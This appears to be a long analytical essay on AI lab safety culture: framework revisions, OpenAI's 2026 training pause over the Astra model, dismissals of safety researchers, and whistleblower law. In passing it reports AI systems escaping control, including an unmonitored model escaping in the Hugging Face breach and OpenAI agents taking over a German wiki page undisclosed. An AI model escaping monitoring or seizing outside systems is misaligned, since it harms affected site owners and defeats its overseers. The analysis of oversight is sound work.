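Leaks reveal disagreements that a company would prefer to keep private, such as the emails to OpenAI's executives, but they have a different bias because they usually come from people who are unhappy with a decision. Someone who thought a week was enough to test GPT-4o had little reason to call a reporter. Leaking is also risky. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, officially for mishandling sensitive information, although they told NPR that this was a pretext (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A lab may therefore have few leaks because it is careful or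 because its staff are more afraid.

Lapses that harm an outside party, such as Hugging Face, are also more likely to come to light than a shortened test. The record therefore probably overrepresents security failures relative to weak tests.

Disclosures also come in clusters that don't match when the lapses happened. The test break-ins at Anthropic and Google took place between January and July 2026, but the public learned of them all between late July and September, after OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its records and journalists had reason to ask about other labs.

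## Is there evidence that one lapse at an AI lab leads to the next?

Nobody has shown from public documents that one safety lapse at an AI lab caused another. Labs have loosened parts of their safety frameworks, naming competition as one reason, but they have also tightened other parts, often in the same revision. In August 2026, OpenAI made a considerable sacrifice by slowing its own work in response to new evidence of danger, which is hard to reconcile with a simple decline in safety standards.

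### Three explanations for repeated lapses

Suppose a lab releases a model with its biology test unfinished. Two months later the same lab does it again, and so does a competitor. As in the workplace studies, the later teams may have copied the earlier one, or all of them may have been under the same pressure. They may also all have found the test uninformative and stopped finishing it before anyone changed the rule.

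| Explanation | When lapses or looser rules should appear | Direction of change | Who should change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | After people learn of an earlier lapse | Toward whatever they saw others do | Those who can see the lapse, such as teammates and close competitors |
| Shared pressure | Around launches and rivals' releases, even if earlier lapses stayed secret | Looser wherever a rule costs time | Whoever is furthest behind, or several labs at once |
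| Learning | After incidents, surprising test results or trouble applying a rule | Stricter where people found danger, looser where a rule proved useless | Whoever has the new information |

Secret lapses would be the best evidence for telling copying apart from competitive pressure, because people can't copy lapses they don't know about. The late safety reports of 2025 don't help much, because everyone in the industry could see them and was also competing.

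The explanations can also work together. A deadline might cause the first lapse, and the example might then make the second one easier.

### The argument that labs are drifting

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies already meet all four conditions that let standards slip at NASA: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakened oversight. They think AI labs are in one respect worse placed than NASA or Boeing, which drifted away from mature standards. AI labs have none, so current industry practice becomes the baseline. Each generation of models that causes no catastrophe then makes it harder to argue for stricter rules for the next one.

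Because this kind of drift doesn't require anyone to break a rule, Barkett and colleagues doubt that adding more rules would be enough.

They have the least evidence for their most important claim, that the burden of proof has shifted onto those who argue for caution, as it did at NASA. The works they cite for it are mostly theoretical writings about AI races, several of them published before 2020, and none is a record of how a lab decided to release a particular model. Some of the frameworks are also evidence against the claim. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, which put the burden on those who wanted to proceed. In February 2026, it moved much of that demand for strong arguments into its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own.

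Barkett and colleagues argue that conditions at AI labs are consistent with normalization, but they acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", because the complete record of normalization exists only after a disaster. Safety researchers have resigned in protest and companies have revised their policies, but both would also happen at organizations that were learning under difficult conditions.

Barkett and colleagues also concede that people in AI safety are much more aware of these dangers than staff at NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator were at a comparable stage. Several labs publish prominent warnings about the risks of their own products. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness doesn't prevent normalization if the organization stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. NASA's history gives their argument some support, because its staff knew exactly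 what had gone wrong with Challenger and the agency still lost Columbia.

### A test based on policy revisions

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test of whether labs are learning or normalizing risk, which researchers could apply to the published versions of the labs' policies. If labs are learning, they should revise their policies after receiving new safety information and qualify or strengthen their capability thresholds. If they are normalizing risk, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that adjust the rules to rivals' behavior should become more entrenched.

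The idea is sensible, but timing will be hard to use as evidence. Suppose rivals release important models twice a month on average, at random times. By chance alone, about 86% of policy revisions would come within 30 days after a release. If safety incidents happened at random once every two months on average, about 39% of revisions would come within 30 days after an incident. Someone looking for a competitive trigger would usually find one, so the reasons a company gives and the content of its changes are more informative than dates.

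A rival's release can also provide safety information, since it may show that a dangerous ability is closer than people thought. The test also does not distinguish labs copying each other from labs responding to the same pressure, because either could lead to looser rules after competitive events.

California's Senate Bill 53 may also influence how companies revise their safety frameworks, because a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less. Anthropic's biggest revision came weeks after the law took effect, although the company did not cite the law as a reason and handles its legal duties in a separate document.

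### How the frameworks have changed

Sorting changes into "looser" and "stricter" takes judgment, but even a rough sorting shows how mixed they are.

| Revision | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Signs that a model could copy itself and survive unaided now prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards | Added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research |
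| Anthropic, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion, gave safety drills lower priority and allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival had released a dangerous model | Made the top cyberattack threshold easier to reach |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security must stop | None |
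| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever rivals did | Added regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| Anthropic, April to July 2026 (four versions) | Narrowed the AI research threshold and gave fewer staff the unredacted risk reports | Let its oversight trust demand outside reviews |

OpenAI's best-known loosening of its safety rules is partly a change in how it measures risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable protections. However, the "medium" limit in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) applied to a model's risk after the company had added safeguards, while "High" in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes what a model can do before safeguards. A very capable model with strong enough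 safeguards could therefore have qualified for release under either version.

The new standard is vaguer, however. The 2023 version called for running the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place, a method OpenAI later called flawed. The 2025 version requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do, on the advice of an internal group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, describes the new structure as more sensible and praises its attention to models misbehaving inside the company. It also criticizes the safeguards sections for not stating how confident OpenAI had to be, which left the document weak as a commitment.

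OpenAI attributed the 2025 revision partly to experience and partly to more frequent model releases. It wanted automated tests that could keep up with those releases. The second reason is consistent with production pressure as well as learning. Automated tests may be adequate, but a team that adopts them because it has less time is not responding to new information about danger.

Anthropic's May 2025 change also looks more like a response to pressure than a result of learning. The company narrowed the list of model thieves that its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop, in the same month it first put ASL-3 protections into effect. It argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of people misusing a model, so a few employees capable of stealing one would add little risk. That may be right, but the changelog doesn't mention any new finding that prompted the change.

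Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI explains. Anthropic gave three reasons for abandoning this approach in the February 2026 rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models now passed most quick biology tests and slower studies finished only after better models had arrived. Second, governments had turned from regulation toward competitiveness. Third, some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve.

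Only the ambiguity of the tests is clearly safety information, and it doesn't obviously favor a looser rule, since Anthropic had been responding to unclear results by adding the safeguards anyway. The case for dropping the unconditional promise rested mainly on what rivals might do. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, had not arisen. It changed its rule in anticipation of competitive events, so a test based on dates could easily miss the connection.

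By December 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covered both harmful manipulation and models that resist control, according to METR. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk eight months earlier. The two competitors therefore took different positions on closely related dangers, so neither competition nor copying can be pushing every rule in the same direction. However, Semafor reported that the heads of both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

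Outside scores could supplement these documents, but the available ones don't track compliance over time. METR's comparison lists which elements each framework contains, and the 2025 assessment of twelve companies' frameworks covered only one point in time. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. If it publishes those reviews and the reviewers keep the same method, the results could become the first useful record of compliance over time.

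### Rules that depend on rivals

The prediction that clauses about rivals will become more entrenched has the best support so far. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a footnote allowing for weaker safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI gave the subject its own section in April 2025, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite made it part of the policy's basic reasoning.

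OpenAI may use its clause to lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Press summaries tended to omit these conditions.

Two labs can't use the clause to undercut each other endlessly, because each must stay above its rival. But the least careful lab then determines how far the others can drop. Suppose three labs have safeguards that score 90, 80 and 50 on some agreed scale. If the first two both invoked the clause against the third, they could drop to 51. The condition about overall risk might stop them, but it becomes easier to meet as the rival's release does more damage, just as one more flyer matters less on a littered street.

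Anthropic ties its conduct to its rivals' in ways that can also make it more careful. If it is clearly ahead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay further work until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic has the resources to match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though it won't necessarily delay anything. Neither commitment requires a delay when the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is when pressure would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

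If Anthropic decides that risk across the industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish that reasoning. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the company's oversight trust must both approve. These requirements at least make it harder for a rival's bad example to change Anthropic's conduct without anyone noticing.

Labs have copied one another's safety measures. OpenAI published its first safety framework three months after Anthropic's and credited other organizations for publishing similar policies. In footnotes to the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which risks to track. No lab has publicly acknowledged skipping a test because a rival had, but a lab that had done so would have strong reason not to admit it.

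### OpenAI slows down

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company said it would slow Astra's development and expand testing before any release.

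Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause and the hold on its largest planned run. Both applied to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI's slowdown is strong evidence that competitive pressure does not always override safety concerns. It came soon after two pieces of safety information, the Hugging Face breach and the Astra tests, and OpenAI accepted both expense and delay. In its August statement, OpenAI did not invoke the clause about rivals.

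An earlier revision of the criteria may have contributed to Astra's Critical rating. In 2023, one route to Critical was finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model could do. The 2025 version changed "all software projects" to many well-protected critical systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed the rating on September 1, described Astra in almost exactly the 2025 terms. Both versions had a second route to Critical, so Astra might have qualified without the change.

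It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework to the letter. The 2025 text required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In mid-August OpenAI paused many Astra workloads but let others continue because they met its new security requirements. A strict reader could object that OpenAI had slowed development instead of halting it, but OpenAI could reply that it had met the condition by specifying the safeguards. An update to the framework was also expected before any model reached this level, but OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document only after the warning about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023.

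The slowdown also came after an accident. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not monitored the escaped model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. NASA also made large changes after losing Challenger, but later undid some of them.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the takeover.

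OpenAI has since extended some of its new practices. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should come before any further frontier reinforcement learning run, which puts the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company resumed frontier training in more isolated environments, which it had used its strongest models to attack. These measures will face a harder test if a competitor takes a clear lead while they are slowing OpenAI down.

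### How well does each explanation fit?

Learning best explains OpenAI's changes after August 2026 and some of Anthropic's smaller revisions, such as the longer interval between full assessments. It doesn't explain why both companies added provisions about rivals' behavior to their rules.

Shared pressure explains those clauses better, and the companies largely say so. It also fits at least one lapse, if OpenAI's executives did respond to a warning about monitoring by pointing to release dates. Competition is a real constraint, but a company that wanted looser rules for other reasons would probably cite it too.

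Copying is the least supported explanation for lapses. The workplace studies make it plausible, and labs clearly watch one another closely enough to borrow safety practices. Drift within a single lab is also plausible, particularly where staff had run tests without monitoring and nothing had gone wrong. But the published record doesn't show who knew about an earlier lapse or whether that knowledge affected what they did next.

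AI labs could find out whether one lapse leads to the next. For each release, they would need to compare the required tests with those completed and note any approved exceptions. They would also need to know how each team's deadline moved and when the team learned of earlier lapses, which access logs and messages could partly reveal. If teams with equally tight deadlines cut more corners only after learning of someone else's lapse, that would suggest copying. If lapses followed the deadlines regardless of what anyone knew, pressure would be the better explanation. Comparing what teams knew before they acted would also help with the reflection problem, which is the difficulty of telling whether a team influenced its peers or was influenced by them.

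Drafts of the frameworks would help show whether a lab dropped a test because of what it had learned or because it was under pressure. A dated proposal to drop the test, with the results that made it look useless, would support the first explanation, but a proposal that first appeared when the test threatened a launch would not.

One lab might not have enough releases to show whether one lapse leads to the next. If 6 of 10 teams that knew about a lapse skipped a test, compared with 2 of 10 that didn't know, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 17% of the time. Several labs would probably have to share their records with an outside researcher, including those for releases where nothing went wrong.

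## What do staff learn from how labs treat people who object?

Staff learn what their lab really approves of from how it treats people who object, regardless of its policy. Studies of other workplaces suggest that people speak up more when doing so has fewer bad consequences for them. AI lab employees repeatedly objected in public in 2026, but there is little evidence of what their colleagues concluded. OpenAI and three researchers it dismissed also disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

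### A policy costs less than a delay

A lab can easily publish a policy welcoming objections, but acting on an objection may mean missing a launch date, so its actions are better evidence of what its leaders care about. If a manager delays a release because an engineer found a missing test, colleagues learn that raising such problems is part of the job, but they learn the opposite if the engineer is criticized in the next review for lacking team spirit. The Chicago police officers who followed their sergeant's example mainly until their annual review were also watching the person who controlled their rewards.

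Objectors are sometimes wrong, and a lab can reject an objection without punishing the person who raised it. If an engineer objects to skipping a test, colleagues may even trust the manager more after hearing a good explanation of why the test wasn't needed, provided the engineer's career doesn't suffer.

More people often hear about a lab's response to an objection than about the objection itself. If an engineer raises a concern about a test and leaves a week later, the whole department notices the departure, but perhaps only six people know which test it was. Most of the department has to guess why the engineer left, because the company often can't explain for privacy reasons.

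### Eight engineers who each feel alone

Pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly think most others accept what they themselves dislike, can arise in a single meeting. In one hypothetical case, ten engineers hear that their team will shorten a biology test. Eight think this is wrong, but nobody says so. Each of the eight knows why they kept quiet, perhaps because they didn't want to be the difficult one again, but takes the others' silence for consent. All eight leave thinking they are nearly alone, and the team shortens the test.

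They overestimate how readily people speak up. If people who disapproved had a 50% chance of saying so, the other seven would all stay silent less than 1% of the time if they disapproved, so their silence would be good evidence that they didn't mind. If the chance were 5%, all seven would stay silent about 70% of the time, and their silence would be very weak evidence.

Punishing someone who objects to a shortcut makes everyone else less likely to speak up. Silence then becomes more common and weaker evidence of approval, and colleagues who don't allow for this will think the shortcut has become more popular. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, people stay silent because they expect someone else to object.

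Psychologists have found such misperceptions in real groups. Prentice and Miller (1993), in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, found that Princeton students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student was. These beliefs can affect what people do. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, 32% of those men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of those who weren't told.

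Staff at AI labs probably don't make this mistake about whether their colleagues worry about AI in general. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). People who know their colleagues share their fears may still carry on because they think they can't change anything.

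Pluralistic ignorance is more likely to concern particular shortcuts than long-run risk. An engineer may know that most of the team fears an eventual catastrophe but not know what they think about finishing one test after the launch.

### Research on speaking up

Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, calls a team psychologically safe if its members believe they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a boss. In her 1996 study of eight hospital units, the better-led units had more recorded medication errors, though she had expected them to make fewer. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, visited the units and ranked them by openness. The more open units tended to have higher recorded rates. Edmondson concluded that this was because nurses there were more willing to report mistakes.

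Edmondson's earlier study covered only eight units, but her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturer also linked psychological safety to asking for help and discussing errors openly, which in turn were linked to better performance. Both studies report correlations, and teams that are already doing well may find it easier to be candid.

Silence is common even among people nobody has punished. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their boss. They often feared being seen as troublemakers. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) describes unspoken rules that people bring to a job, such as never embarrassing the boss in public or never raising a problem without solid data. The second rule would silence a lab engineer who suspects a danger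 that nobody has tested for.

The effect of retaliation on later reporting is harder to measure. In surveys of American workers by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a research organization, the share of witnesses to misconduct who reported it rose from 69% in 2017 to 86% in 2020. Among those who reported it, the share who said they suffered retaliation rose from 44% to 79% over the same period. More reports also give employers more occasions to retaliate, so these figures don't show that retaliation encourages reporting.

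In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the government when American states raised unemployment benefits. Higher benefits replace more of the income people lose with their jobs but don't directly make workplaces more dangerous, so this is good evidence that fear of losing income keeps some people quiet. However, well-paid AI researchers can usually find another job quickly, so they may worry more about losing equity, their reputation or access to the work.

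### An agreement that nobody could mention

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said he had expected refusing to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

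Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision that allowed it to do so and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such provisions. OpenAI removed the clause against criticizing the company from its exit paperwork and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

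The agreement could have produced pluralistic ignorance even if OpenAI never enforced it. Staff who saw a colleague leave without complaint couldn't tell whether the colleague was content or had signed the agreement. They may also have noticed that the company changed its terms only after a reporter obtained them.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how high the stakes were, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were locked in a race.

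In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Executives at both labs have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, since more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better.

Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Giving up that equity made his disapproval more credible to colleagues than a complaint that cost him nothing, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

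Two senior Anthropic employees then publicly agreed with some of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who had criticized xAI a year earlier, wrote that employees tended to be more concerned the more senior they were.

Other staff could see that senior colleagues felt able to say this under their own names, which is better evidence of tolerance than a written policy. But Anthropic's leaders also warn that AI could be catastrophic, so Hubinger and Marks were partly repeating the company's own position. An engineer who accused a manager of dropping a required test would be taking a different risk, and Hubinger and Marks's posts are a poor guide to how the company would treat that engineer.

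### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. He explained his departure in an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

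*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling his colleagues smart and hard-working. He thought the recent mistakes came from how quickly and flexibly people worked, as Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reported, and he wanted layers of safeguards so that one human error could not lead to disaster. If he is right, a lab can have a poor safety culture even when most people there are trying to do the right thing.

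He also wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk. This detail comes from *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 describes the essay and the reaction to it. Some people online mocked him for speaking up only after he had made his money, and one wanted everyone who resigns on principle to disclose how many shares they had sold. Others replied that such attacks would silence more people, since employees without savings can't afford to speak.

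Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI punished Robinson. His former colleagues could still conclude that someone with a large role in the company's safety rules had given up on changing its culture from within.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

The day before Robinson's essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, were no longer at OpenAI. The company said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information and that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust". It denied that their safety concerns or willingness to speak out had anything to do with the dismissals, according to Associated Press reporter Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

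Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the three said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

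Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says they followed "the working norms of the time" and denies that they were the source of a press leak. They feared that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and wrote that everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is".

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has good reason to restrict sensitive information, since details of a security weakness could help an attacker, and it may be unable to discuss those details. But the three may have done only what many colleagues did. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, took a position between the two sides. According to 爱范儿, he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step.

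That detail matters to the remaining staff even if OpenAI is entirely right. Dismissing someone for a clear breach should strengthen the rule they broke, but if colleagues don't know what the breach was, the dismissal may strengthen a much broader norm. A researcher who wants to send METR a transcript can't tell whether this is still allowed, so their safest course is not to send it.

Staff could also compare the dismissals with OpenAI's response to the breach itself. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation. The company has not announced that it disciplined any of the managers or on-call staff who failed to act on the warnings, although it may have done so privately. From what is public, an employee could conclude that mishandling information about an incident is riskier than failing to prevent one.

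OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR, on November 16, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements show that OpenAI still has some official contact with outside evaluators, but not whether ordinary staff feel free to speak candidly with them.

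In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Axios gave no count of these employees, but its report suggests that the dismissals had not silenced everyone at OpenAI.

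### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, urged lab staff to do so in October. He argued that the labs' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model (Bengio, 2026). He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He has an interest in the outcome, because he hopes some of them will join nonprofits like LawZero, which he founded to build safer AI.

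Bengio quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and focused on making their own work as safe as possible. For someone in that position, leaving could end a kind of self-deception that Bengio recognized from his own career. The people who stay also learn from the departure that at least one colleague found the situation unacceptable.

The case for staying goes back at least to 1970, when the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organization, which then loses the members most likely to complain. If two people on a team of ten each have a 50% chance of objecting to a shortened test, the other eight each have a 5% chance, and they all act independently, the chance that somebody objects is about 83%. If the two leave and people like the other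 eight replace them, it falls to about 40%. Bengio's appeal would have this effect almost by design, because it targets the staff who care most about safety.

But an objection does little if managers ignore it, so the disagreement depends largely on whether insiders can still change decisions. The evidence is mixed. Before the Hugging Face breach, executives reportedly dismissed two employees' warnings about monitoring. But Constantin reported that OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model around the time Robinson's essay appeared, because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. That decision depended on someone running the tests properly and reporting the failure.

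People who leave can still enforce norms from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned and planned to join METR. He argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety. His departure may strengthen METR more than it weakens Anthropic. But evaluators depend on insiders to explain the records and notice what is missing, as Korbak's role in the Hugging Face investigation shows. They would find out less if all such insiders left.

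Bengio's advice therefore seems strongest for employees whose warnings go unanswered or whose work mainly makes the lab look careful. It is weaker for those who can stop a release or who decide whether a test counts as complete. Hirschman also thought a credible threat to leave makes managers listen, and an employee who resigns without first making the objection clear gives up that leverage.

### What the law protects

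Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has protected lab employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Labs may not retaliate against them for reporting certain problems to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Contracts can't forbid these reports either, so a lab could not use an agreement like OpenAI's old one to block them.

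The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's own requirements for AI developers. The law defines catastrophic risk using thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

The second ground, a violation of the law, is probably more useful for corner-cutting. Few engineers could show that one shortened biology test creates a specific and substantial danger. But skipping a test that a large developer's published framework requires may itself violate the law, unless the developer can argue from the framework's wording that the test was optional.

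If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. However, the law doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR among the people employees can safely report to. Engineers outside safety roles don't qualify for these protections, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a manager.

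The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, goes further in one respect. It can protect people who go public, for example after the authorities have failed to act on a report.

Senate Bill 53 also requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. A channel helps only if staff know about it and trust it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

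An anonymous survey could show whether staff believe a lab's published policy. It could ask whether they know where to report a skipped test, whether they would report one, and whether they think their colleagues would. Comparing the last two answers would reveal any pluralistic ignorance about reporting. If OpenAI had run such a survey before and after October 2026, it could have tested whether the dismissals made people afraid to speak.

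## Which measures stop a violation from spreading?

Coaching supervisors has the best experimental support. In a randomized trial at one factory, it raised the safety scores that outside inspectors gave. Aviation and nuclear power have used confidential reporting and inspection for decades, but nobody can say how many accidents these measures prevented. None of the research took place in an AI lab, and most of it measured how safe a workplace was or how often people broke rules, not whether one violation led to the next.

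### Coaching supervisors

Most companies officially put safety first, so employees judge the real priorities partly by what their supervisor talks about. If a team lead asks about the launch date every morning but about safety tests only in the last week before it, an engineer on the team will probably conclude that the date matters more.

Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, tried to change such conversations at a company that builds sections of large metal structures. They randomly selected 13 of its 26 supervisors to receive feedback. For this feedback, they phoned workers at random times and asked how much the supervisor had emphasized safety, speed and teamwork in their last conversation. Each selected supervisor then saw a bar chart of the average answers from seven to nine workers and set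 a target for each topic. Six weeks later, these supervisors had a second session with new figures.

| Average score | Coached teams, before | Coached teams, after | Other teams, before | Other teams, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's emphasis on safety (1 to 3) | 1.84 | 2.78 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Supervisor's emphasis on speed (1 to 3) | 2.27 | 1.41 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
| Workers' reports of their own safe behavior (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
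| Outside safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

The audit scores are the most convincing result, because two consultants produced them without knowing which supervisors had received feedback. Workers' own answers could reflect what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

The study covered only 26 teams in a single factory. The researchers planned a follow-up after a year but canceled it when the company changed owners, so nobody measured whether the improvement lasted. The paper also reports average teamwork ratings below 1 on a scale that starts at 1. That error doesn't affect the audits, but it is a reason to replicate the study.

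Coaching took only two sessions of 30 to 45 minutes per supervisor, led by a graduate student who had trained for about an hour. However, the coached supervisors also talked much less about speed, and Zohar and Polachek did not report whether production slowed.

In Denmark, Pete Kines and colleagues found that foremen can talk more about safety without talking less about the work. EU-OSHA's *Improving Construction Site Safety Through Safety Communication of Foremen* describes how they coached four construction foremen in eight sessions over 16 weeks and compared them with three who received no coaching. Before the coaching, workers recalled safety coming up in only 6% to 16% of conversations. Conversations about production and quality did not become less common afterward. The share of safety observations that met the rules rose by 7% in one coached group and 12% in the other, with no significant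 trend in the uncoached groups.

The Danish researchers did not assign foremen at random. Safety improved in both coached groups, but talk about safety rose significantly in only one, so the talk may not explain all of the improvement.

Schwatka et al. (2019) describe several similar studies with comparable results, including one in which workers used earplugs more and had fewer injuries. But Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (*Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*) found only a handful of such experiments, most of them about supervisors. Their own field experiment, with 520 healthcare employees in five organizations, also improved scores for safety climate and behavior.

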